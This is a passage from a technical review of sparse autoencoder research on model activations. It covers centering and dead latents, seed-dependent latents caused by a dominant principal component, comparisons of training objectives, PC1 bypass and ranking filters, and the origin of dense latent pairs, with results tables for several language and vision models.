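| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times as large. Quadrupling the uncentered dictionary's size added only 12 concepts, probably because most of the new latents were dead. In a comparable uncentered dictionary with 64 active latents per token, only about 1,400 of 8,192 latents were alive.

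The concept test covers one layer of one model and includes no dictionary trained with AuxK. It uses only the 187 of 833 concepts that earlier dictionaries for a related model had captured at least moderately well. This selection makes the test sensitive to differences between dictionaries, but it also means that 127 out of 187 overstates how much known biology the latents cover.

The choice of center made a practical difference in 4 of the 19 models. A few very long vectors can pull the arithmetic mean far away from ordinary tokens, and subtracting it then gives those tokens a new offset, as in the spike model of the theory section. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, which Gao and colleagues had also used. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Because the total adds up distances rather than squared distances, a very long vector pulls no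 harder than any other. The table shows the percentage of latents that start dead in the four affected models, each at the layer where the two centers differ most.

| Model | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

Subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than not centering in three of the four models, two of which are language models. Anyone who centers the activations of a model with massive activations should therefore check which center the software uses.

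Centering also reduces dead latents in other kinds of dictionary, though with less control over sparsity. With JumpReLU, it reduced the share of dead latents after training from 63% to zero in DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero in Stable Diffusion 3.5. JumpReLU dictionaries for AlphaFold3 and the DNA model Evo1 also had no dead latents, but only with more than 640 latents active per token, against a target of 64.

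### Why centering fails on Evo1

In Simon and colleagues' experiments on Evo1, subtracting the average lowered the share of latents that start dead from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. These results contradict their summary for general readers, which states that subtracting the average eliminates dead latents in every model they tested.

Centering removed all the deaths by ReLU, as expected, but many latents stayed dead because they never ranked in the top k. Nearly all the places in the top k went to latents that point along the 4 principal components (of 4,096) that hold 99% of the variance. After centering, the variance of the pre-activations was typically 2.9 times as large for live latents as for dead ones.

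Variance alone doesn't always determine which latents die. A latent that responds weakly to the same signal as a stronger one peaks on the same tokens, so it never outranks the stronger latent, even if its own variance is moderately high. A latent with less variance can stay alive if it peaks on tokens where the dominant latents activate weakly.

To test whether the unequal variances cause dead latents, Simon and colleagues changed the variance λ of each principal component to λ^(1−a), where a = 0 leaves the data unchanged and a = 1 whitens it fully. As a increased, the share of latents that start dead fell steadily from 73% to zero at a ≈ 0.6. At that setting, a component that began with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much, so the variances need not be equal to prevent latents from starting dead. However, whitening changes what the dictionary learns, because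 errors in low-variance directions count for more.

They propose the effective rank of the normalized activations (roughly, how many directions share the variance) as a warning sign. In Evo1 it is about 3, or 0.07% of the 4,096 coordinates. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the coordinate count, but this rule gives false alarms. In their comparison of the worst layer of each model, eight layers fell below 2%. In five of them, more than 20% of latents were still dead at the start of training after centering, but in the other three at most 2.3% were.

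*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem in language models. Attention outputs lie mostly in a smaller subspace than residual stream activations do, and dictionaries trained on activations of lower effective dimension have more dead latents. The paper proposes Active Subspace Initialization, which starts all latents inside the high-variance subspace and leaves the data unchanged. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues could make the method work only by starting all 8,192 latents on a single line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

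None of the five language models came close to this condition in the residual stream. Even in their worst layers, the effective rank was at least 19% of the number of coordinates. But these figures are for normalized tokens. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction dominates the raw activations of GPT-2 and several larger language models. That direction can make latents unstable even when few of them are dead.

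## Experiments on autoencoders: one dominant direction and unstable latents

A dictionary with few dead latents can still learn different latents from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan found that in language models where the first principal component (PC1) accounts for nearly all the variance, most of the latents that look most important have no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another random seed. Most of the important latents do recur if PC1 is removed before training, or if latents aligned with PC1 are left out of the ranking. Neither step makes the dictionary as a whole much more stable, and a third to a half of all latents still have no match.

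### The most important latents are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on the middle-layer outputs of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the layer has coordinates, with 64 active per token. They used five million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as training data. For most models they trained five dictionaries that differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They subtracted the mean activation first, so mean-centering does not prevent the problems described here.

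They ranked latents by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. The table lists the models in order of PC1's share of the variance. For each model, it gives the percentage of latents shared with another seed's dictionary (decoder cosine of at least 0.7), both among the most important latents and among all live ones.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | All live latents |
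|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-2 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 39.5 | 63.2 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 71.6 | 62.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 22.5 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 30.0 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
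| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 58.1 |

In the five worst models (GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythias), 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents have no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The problem affects only the top of the ranking. The top 300 recur more often than the average latent in every model, and importance and reproducibility are weakly correlated over the whole dictionary (0.11 to 0.19). But researchers who use such a ranking to choose latents to study usually look only at the top.

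Tiles, the latents that together reconstruct PC1, explain the pattern. At most 2.6% of them have a match in another run, while latents less aligned with PC1 are shared at the ordinary rate. The few latents that point almost exactly along PC1 recur in every run, but half of the dictionaries have no such latents. Tiles make up about 1% of live latents, yet their share of total importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

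The two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 holds 70% to 78% of the variance, do not show the problem. Comparing layers within a single model gives better evidence that PC1 is responsible. At layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds about 93% of the variance, 14% and 8% of the top 50 were shared. At the last layer, where PC1 holds 11%, 96% were shared.

Something besides PC1's share of the variance also affects the top-50 sharing rate. PC1's share is about 97% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but their sharing rates are 5.5% and 39.5%, respectively. Delisle and Tan point out that Llama's tiles fire almost exclusively on the special token that opens each text and account for less of the total importance. Firing on the first token can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-2's massive activations also occur almost entirely on first tokens.

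### Why removing one tile does so much damage

In theory, tiles have large components outside PC1 that cancel each other, and removing one tile leaves the others' components uncancelled. To test this, Delisle and Tan split each of the top 50 latents' contributions into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, then removed one part at a time. In GPT-2, removing whole latents one by one raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats per prediction. Removing only the perpendicular parts raised it by 4.71, and removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 0.06. In all nine models tested, removing only the perpendicular parts produced at least 71% of the loss increase from removing whole latents.

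This result fits the theory but does not establish it, because ordinary latents also have nearly all their length outside PC1. In the Gemma-2 models, where few of the top 50 latents are tiles, the parts perpendicular to PC1 also reproduced all the damage.

Removing many latents at once is a better test. If their perpendicular parts cancel, removing all of them together should do much less damage than removing them separately. Delisle and Tan did this for the top 50 latents in Qwen:

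| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate removals | All 50 removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole latents | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Part perpendicular to PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

As the theory predicts, the perpendicular parts cause most of the damage when latents are taken one at a time, but the parts along PC1 cause most of it when latents are taken together. Delisle and Tan also measured directly how much the perpendicular parts cancel. For a group of PC1-aligned latents, they divided the sum of these parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their vector sum. The ratio was 457 in Qwen and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 1 for random groups of latents.

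The theory treats all exact ways of tiling PC1 as equally good, which is not quite true in a trained dictionary. Delisle and Tan restarted the PC1-aligned latents from random values and retrained only those latents, 40 times across eight models. None of the new groups came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original group reached with the same additional training, probably because the other latents had adapted to the original group.

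### Penalizing large activations

Tiling requires larger activations than a single aligned latent, so a penalty on activation size should discourage it. Delisle and Tan added β‖z‖₁ to the TopK loss on GPT-2, with five seeds for each value of β. They repeated the experiment on activations without PC1. The partly aligned latents in the table have 1% to 30% of their squared length along PC1.

| β | Top 50 shared | Partly aligned latents | Content FVU | Top 50 shared, without PC1 |
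|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 65 | 0.1394 | 65.8% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 97 | 0.1389 | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 461 | 0.1387 | 91.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 1,307 | 0.1387 | 94.8% |

At β = 0.3, nearly all of the top 50 latents recur, and reconstruction is no worse. This is strong evidence that the instability comes from the training objective as well as the data. But the mechanism is less simple than the theory suggests. The number of partly aligned latents rose twentyfold, when it should have fallen if the penalty had replaced the tiles with one aligned latent. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, and 72% of all partly aligned latents were now shared.

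The last column shows that the penalty also makes latents more reproducible when there is no PC1 to tile, so part of its effect may be unrelated to massive activations.

The right value of β depends on the setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and a limit on gradient size, β = 0.3 left a median of only 53 live latents. Content FVU was 1.00, so the dictionaries did no better outside PC1 than predicting the mean.

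Starting one latent along PC1 also prevents tiling, without changing the objective. In the ten-seed experiment, this reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. Plain TopK can therefore keep a solution with almost no tiles, although random starts lead to dozens, often alongside an aligned latent. But content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of live latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106.

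The number of tiles depends more on k than on the size of the dictionary. Halving or doubling the number of latents left about 65 tiles, while lowering k from 64 to 32 reduced the number of tiles to 35. This makes sense because when a token has a massive activation, the dictionary uses nearly all its active latents on PC1. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents on such tokens had at least 1% of their squared length along PC1.

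Delisle and Tan then compared five training objectives. The table shows top-50 sharing rates for five of the eight models they tested. For this comparison they ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest activations, so the TopK figures are not directly comparable with those above (the rate for Llama-3.1-8B is 56% in the table and 39.5% above).

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
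|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |

ReLU with an L1 penalty is the only objective that works in every model. The version of JumpReLU tested here adjusts its thresholds on a schedule and does not penalize activation size.

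Gated dictionaries, an intermediate case, compute separately which latents are active and how strongly each one fires, and their sparsity penalty applies only to which latents are active. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation strength with β = 0.1. When this penalty could change only the parameters that set the strength, top-50 sharing rose from 11% to 89%. When it could change only the encoder weights used for both computations, sharing was 10%. The increase therefore comes from limiting how strongly latents fire. Gated results are also sensitive to tuning. Raising the sparsity coefficient from 7 to 8 on Pythia-6.9B increased sharing from 15% to 77%, and one of the three Qwen runs in the table failed to train properly.

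The stability of ReLU with L1 comes with lower explained variance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared objectives on layer 7 of GPT-2. A ReLU dictionary with L1 explained 83.3% of the variance with 62 active latents per token, while a TopK dictionary explained 89.2% with 64. In Delisle and Tan's five-seed experiment, adding a small penalty to TopK avoided this loss of explained variance.

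### Removing PC1 or filtering the ranking

PC1 bypass changes the training data and leaves the objective alone. It has three steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and the unit vector v along PC1 from a sample of activations.
2. Train the dictionary to reconstruct (x − μ) − (v·(x − μ)) v, which has no component along PC1.
3. Add μ and (v·(x − μ)) v to the dictionary's output before passing it to the language model.

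The language model still receives the exact PC1 component, including the massive activations that its attention sinks depend on. The method stores one extra number per token.

Post-hoc filtering excludes from the importance ranking every latent with at least 1% of its squared length along PC1, which is between 0.7% and 3.9% of live latents. It needs no retraining and leaves the dictionary's reconstructions unchanged.

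The table compares the two methods. The last two columns come from separate evaluations, each comparing bypass with a standard dictionary. Splice cost is the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | With filter | With bypass | Fall in content FVU | Fall in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
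| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

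The filter makes the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass does, so anyone who only wants a more reliable ranking has little reason to retrain. In Pythia-160M, removing one principal component raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%. Removing more brought little further benefit, with sharing staying between 74% and 90% for up to 50 components removed.

Bypass also improves reconstruction, but the improvement is large only in Qwen, where PC1 takes up much more of the dictionary's capacity. On an ordinary Qwen token, about 27 of the 64 active latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. Bypass frees these latents for other content. It also stores one extra number, but this explains little of the gain in Qwen, since bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement when the active latents were reduced to 63 to compensate. In the three other models tested with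 63 active latents, bypass kept 68% to 80% of the improvement.

The smaller improvements in splice cost are less certain, because they come from one seed per model and 256 text sequences. In a separate comparison with three seeds and 64 sequences, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 with either dictionary, while Qwen's still fell from 2.505 to 2.462.

Both methods leave PC1 out of the analysis, but the language models depend on it. Replacing the PC1 component with its average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. In GPT-2, using the average for each token position instead brought the loss back to 3.93, so the model uses almost nothing in the component beyond token position. The same replacement left Qwen's loss at 4.44, so Qwen's filtered ranking omits a direction that carries other information the model uses.

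### Interpretability, probing and steering

More reproducible latents are not necessarily more useful. Delisle and Tan tested whether bypass makes latents easier to interpret by having one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict where the latent fires. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. They used one dictionary of each kind for each model studied.

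For the 100 most important latents, scores rose in GPT-2, Qwen and all three Pythia models tested. In GPT-2, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with one pair of models, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 when the two models swapped roles. Scores for 100 random latents hardly changed in GPT-2, so the benefit comes from selecting different latents rather than from making latents clearer overall.

In Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and they fell similarly after the role swap. Scores also fell slightly in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's tiles fire almost only on the first token, which may make them easy to describe and predict. If so, a latent can have an excellent interpretability score even if it appears only because of the random seed used in training.

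Bypass made almost no difference to sparse probing, in which a simple classifier uses a few latents to recognise properties of a text. When the classifiers used 20 latents, average accuracy across four tasks on sentiment, news topics and emotions changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising because the latents were selected for being informative about the task rather than for high ablation scores. A classifier that used the full activation did equally well with or without PC1.

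The benefit was clearer in steering. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. They copied the latents' activations from a similar sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. An edit counted as successful only if the preference stayed the same when they instead copied activations from a sentence in which a different noun had changed.

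| Model | Standard ranking | With filter | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The filtered and standard rankings use the same dictionary, so the dictionary already had useful latents that the standard top 50 missed. Doubling the strength of the edits raised the filtered ranking's success rates to 47–73% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, while the standard ranking's stayed below 1%.

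The benefit does not extend to every model or task. In a second version of the experiment, neither method helped Pythia-6.9B, where every ranking scored 0%, and neither made much difference in Llama-3.1-8B. On a task about which person in a sentence receives an object, the filter raised GPT-2's success rate from 0.4% to 12.3%, but no ranking exceeded 4% in any other model.

### How far the result depends on the measure and the data

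Setting a tile to zero while the rest of its group stays active creates a combination that rarely or never occurs in normal use. Delisle and Tan therefore tried what they call support-preserving resampling, which replaces each positive activation with another positive value from the same latent and leaves zeros unchanged. The table shows top-50 sharing under this measure.

| Model | Standard | With bypass |
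|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.5% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.5% | 95.5% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the problem disappears without any repair. This is probably because massive activations have nearly the same size every time, so a tile's new activation is close to its old one and the cancellation still holds. In Pythia-1.4B, the top latents remain unstable, so zeroing cannot be the only cause. Delisle and Tan tested only a preselected part of each dictionary for the models above 160 million parameters, so these figures are less complete.

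The problem looks more widespread under other measures of importance. The Gemma-2 models do not show the problem when latents are ranked by ablation, but they do under another common measure, which multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the loss. By that measure, only 16% of the top 50 latents are shared in Gemma-2-9B and 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B, both below the 58% for their dictionaries as a whole. Bypass raised the two rates to 46.5% and 63%.

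The length of the training texts also matters. Delisle and Tan cut every text to 128 tokens, and many WikiText entries are shorter still, so first tokens make up a far larger share of the data than they would in long documents. If the 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens with unusually long vectors were all first tokens, using 1,024-token texts would reduce their share to about 0.1%. By the spike formula, PC1's share of the variance would then drop from 97% to about 68%, close to its share in Gemma-2-9B, where the ablation ranking worked well.

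Excluding the first position from the ranking raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In Qwen, PC1 accounts for 99.7% of the variance even without first tokens, so short texts cannot be the main reason it dominates.

### Seed dependence without a dominant direction

Most seed dependence remains after removing PC1. Across the models, the share of all live latents with a match in another run is 47% to 66% in standard dictionaries and 44% to 68% in those with the bypass. Only Qwen improves substantially, from 48% to 61%, and in GPT-2 the share falls slightly. There are too few tiles to account for the remaining mismatches.

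Earlier work had already found unstable latents in a setting where massive activations are unlikely to be the cause. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mostly trained dictionaries on the outputs of individual MLPs rather than on the residual stream. Middle layers add little to massive activations, so their MLP outputs should be largely free of them. Two dictionaries for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

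Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary thus lacks meaningful latents that training with another seed would produce. Paulo and Belrose also found that the proportion of shared latents fell with larger dictionaries and higher k, and rose with longer training.

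Sharing rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers define a match differently. Paulo and Belrose require a latent's encoder and decoder directions to match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7, while Delisle and Tan compare only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two latents that point in opposite directions can count as a match. Allowing several latents to have the same partner matters less. When Delisle and Tan required one-to-one matches on GPT-2, the top-50 rate for standard dictionaries changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

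Gerasimov and colleagues studied seed dependence by training 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. They then removed random groups of either stable or unstable latents, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

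This seems to contradict the finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible because the two experiments measure different things. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random groups of latents, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 latents that did the most damage when removed individually. Removing a group of tiles together can do much less damage than the sum of their individual scores suggests. After removing PC1, Delisle and Tan found the same pattern as Gerasimov and colleagues, with the ten most important latents shared at 1.4 to 2 times the rate for the whole dictionary.

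Massive activations probably also accounted for less of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data than in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, where PC1 held 97% of it. If PC1 had held as much in Gerasimov and colleagues' data, a dictionary that reproduced it well would have explained at least about 97% of the variance, but their TopK dictionaries explained 89.2%. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalized the activations before training, which may have reduced the spikes.

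Their unstable latents, unlike tiles, fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, often in response to spelling, such as words that begin with "El". But as with tiles, the latents change from run to run while the subspace they occupy stays largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

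A tiled PC1 is an extreme case of the same ambiguity, with a single direction in place of a plane. More training doesn't resolve this ambiguity. After ten billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries were still unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

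## Ablation and retraining studies of dense latents

A latent that fires on more than about 10% of tokens is unlikely to represent a specific concept, and researchers disagree about whether such dense latents are training artifacts. Outlier dimensions are one possible cause, because a dictionary has to reconstruct an outlier direction wherever it appears. In Gemma 2 2B, the model for which the evidence is most detailed, outliers explain only a few dense latents. The others depend on ordinary properties of the text or the prediction, or have no known explanation. Retraining experiments show that dense latents originate in the model's activations, but they don't show that each one corresponds to something the model represents.

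### Recurring dense latents in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in a range of dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, trained with different sizes and settings. The same few kept appearing:

| Latent | Share of tokens | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | About 40% | More strongly towards the end of the text |
| Early position | About 35% | More strongly towards the start, but not on the first token |
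| First token | About 30% | Strongly on the first token, weakly on others |
| Repetition | About 20% | Most strongly on series of dates, chapter numbers and repeated phrases |

The first-token latent probably comes from GPT-2's massive activations, because its value on first tokens is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8, and massive activations are similarly constant. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of this latent's activations must have occurred on other tokens. Gao and colleagues could not interpret those weaker activations. They suspect interference, meaning that ordinary tokens happen to have a small component along the first-token direction. A massive activation can apparently produce a dense latent even though it occurs only once per text.

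Among the ten densest latents, Gao and colleagues often found two with nearly opposite decoder directions. The first-token and repetition latents always had such an opposite, and the less dense member of each pair looked uninterpretable. They suggested that these pairs were a failure of optimization, with the second latent canceling unwanted activations of the first. For example, if the first-token latent fired weakly on an ordinary token, its opposite would fire too and subtract the error.

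The choice of k can also create dense latents. With k = 512, two thirds of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well by learning the highest-variance directions and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues found many dense latents in these dictionaries, and removing a single latent no longer had a narrow effect on the model's predictions. The problem began around k = 256, well above the 32 to 64 active latents typical of experiments in the previous sections.

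### Why dense latents come in pairs

Pairs of opposite latents do not require a failure of optimization. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a single latent covers only half of a line. Suppose a quantity a varies along the unit direction v and takes both positive and negative values. Two latents with decoder directions v and −v reproduce it exactly:

a v = max(a, 0) v + max(−a, 0) (−v)

Only one of the two latents fires on any given token. If *a* is rarely zero, one or the other fires on nearly every token, so at least one must be dense.

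If a never falls below −m, a single latent could also represent it by firing with strength a + m while the dictionary's bias contributes −m v. This usually incurs a larger L1 penalty than using the pair. For example, if a is equally often −3, −1, 1 and 3, the pair's activations average 2 per token, while the single latent's average 3.

More generally, suppose the bias is at a point c on the line, with one latent covering values above c and the other covering values below it. The average penalty is proportional to E|a − c|, which is smallest when c is the median of a. A single latent needs c to be the minimum, so it matches the pair's penalty only if a takes its lowest value on at least half of all tokens. A sparse feature meets this condition because it is zero on most tokens, but a quantity that varies on most tokens gets two latents in the exact solution with the lowest penalty. *How Optimality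 Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also derives dense pairs from the training objective, using a solvable model of data that varies along one line.

TopK has no L1 penalty but can favour a pair for a related reason. When a is close to the centre, both latents in the pair have small activations, so leaving them out adds little error. The single latent's activation, a + m, is large on most tokens and takes up one of the k places.

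A constant offset has the same sign on every token, and a massive activation also has a fixed sign, so a latent that represents either one doesn't need a paired latent for the opposite sign. If most of a dictionary's dense latents came from outliers, many of them should therefore be unpaired.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured how common pairs are. With e for a latent's encoder direction and d for its decoder direction, they define the antipodality score of latent i as

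sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Two latents with exactly opposite encoder and decoder directions score (−1)(−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. A score of 0.9 corresponds to encoder and decoder cosines of about −0.95 each. The same trend appeared in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

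*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of this work, adds that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This contradicts the idea that one cancels the other's unwanted activations, since both would have to be active at once. Interference might still explain the latent opposite GPT-2's first-token latent, but it cannot explain most pairs.

The workshop version also reports that dense latents align unusually closely with the dictionary's bias. The calculation above can explain this without a constant offset. The best bias sits at the median value of each feature, which is zero for sparse features and usually nonzero for dense ones, so the bias should consist largely of dense directions.

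If pairs exist only because activations cannot be negative, a dictionary that allows negative activations should be able to replace each pair with one latent. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes such latents. Pushing one in its positive and negative directions has opposite effects on the language model. But in a blinded check, the two sides rarely stood for opposites that a judge could name, such as singular and plural. Gao and colleagues' observation that one member of each pair looked uninterpretable is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because one end of a meaningful direction may be hard to describe.

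### Removing the dense directions

To find out whether dense latents come from the model or from dictionary training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions that dense latents occupy and trained again:

1. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text.
2. They found the subspace spanned by its dense latents and set every activation's component in that subspace to zero.
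3. They trained a new dictionary on the modified activations.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the subspace of an equally large set of latents that were not dense.

The dictionary trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control dictionary still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In all of these dictionaries, the number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

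The experiment rules out the possibility that the training procedure produces dense latents regardless of the data, because the new dictionary would then have learned them again in other directions. It does not rule out artifacts that the training objective produces only on particular kinds of data.

A hypothetical model could have large random variation in one plane of its activation space, equally strong in all directions within the plane, with everything outside the plane sparse. A dictionary would cover the plane with at least two pairs of opposite latents, and each latent in a pair would fire on up to half of all tokens. Removing the plane would remove the dense latents, as in the experiment. But the pairs could point in any direction within the plane, so no single latent would correspond to anything in the model.

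Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds helps distinguish these cases, and the result favours the hypothetical one. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace matches across seeds but the individual dense latents do not. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern for latents that rarely have a match in dictionaries from other seeds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats this pattern as an approximate symmetry. Reordering or rescaling latents never changes what a dictionary can reconstruct, and mixing latents that often fire together may change it very little.

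Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the same space as the model's true dense features without lining up with them. For example, they had difficulty telling apart latents that track the distance from the last full stop and latents that track the distance from the last line break. The title's claim that dense latents are features is too strong, because the experiment supports it only for the subspace as a whole.

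Because dense latents come in opposite pairs, 100 of them span only about 50 dimensions, whereas 100 sparse latents span close to 100. The control probably removed more dimensions than the dense subspace has, but much less variance. A better control would remove a set of directions with the same variance as the dense subspace, to test whether dense latents depend on that subspace specifically or on high variance in general.

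The retraining result comes from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where dense latents are more common than in the middle of the model and include kinds that are rare elsewhere. It might also hold in earlier layers, where position and topic matter more, but that needs a separate test.

### What the dense latents respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They chose reasonable rather than exact cutoffs, and a few latents met the criteria for two classes.

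| Class | Criterion | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, distance from the start in all layers |
| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
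| Context binding | More than 75% of the changes produced by steering are towards the intended topic | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder norm lies in ten directions that barely affect the output directly | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses begin with the same character | Last layer |
| PC1 | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | One pair of latents |

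The PC1 class is the most obvious candidate for an effect of outliers, but it is small. One pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of PC1, and the other dense latents align little with PC1 or even with the top five components combined. Layer 25 has about 105 dense latents (its 21 dense alphabet latents are 20% of the total), so a single pair would be about 2% of them. In layer 12, changing the dictionary's size or sparsity neither removed the PC1-aligned latents nor added many more.

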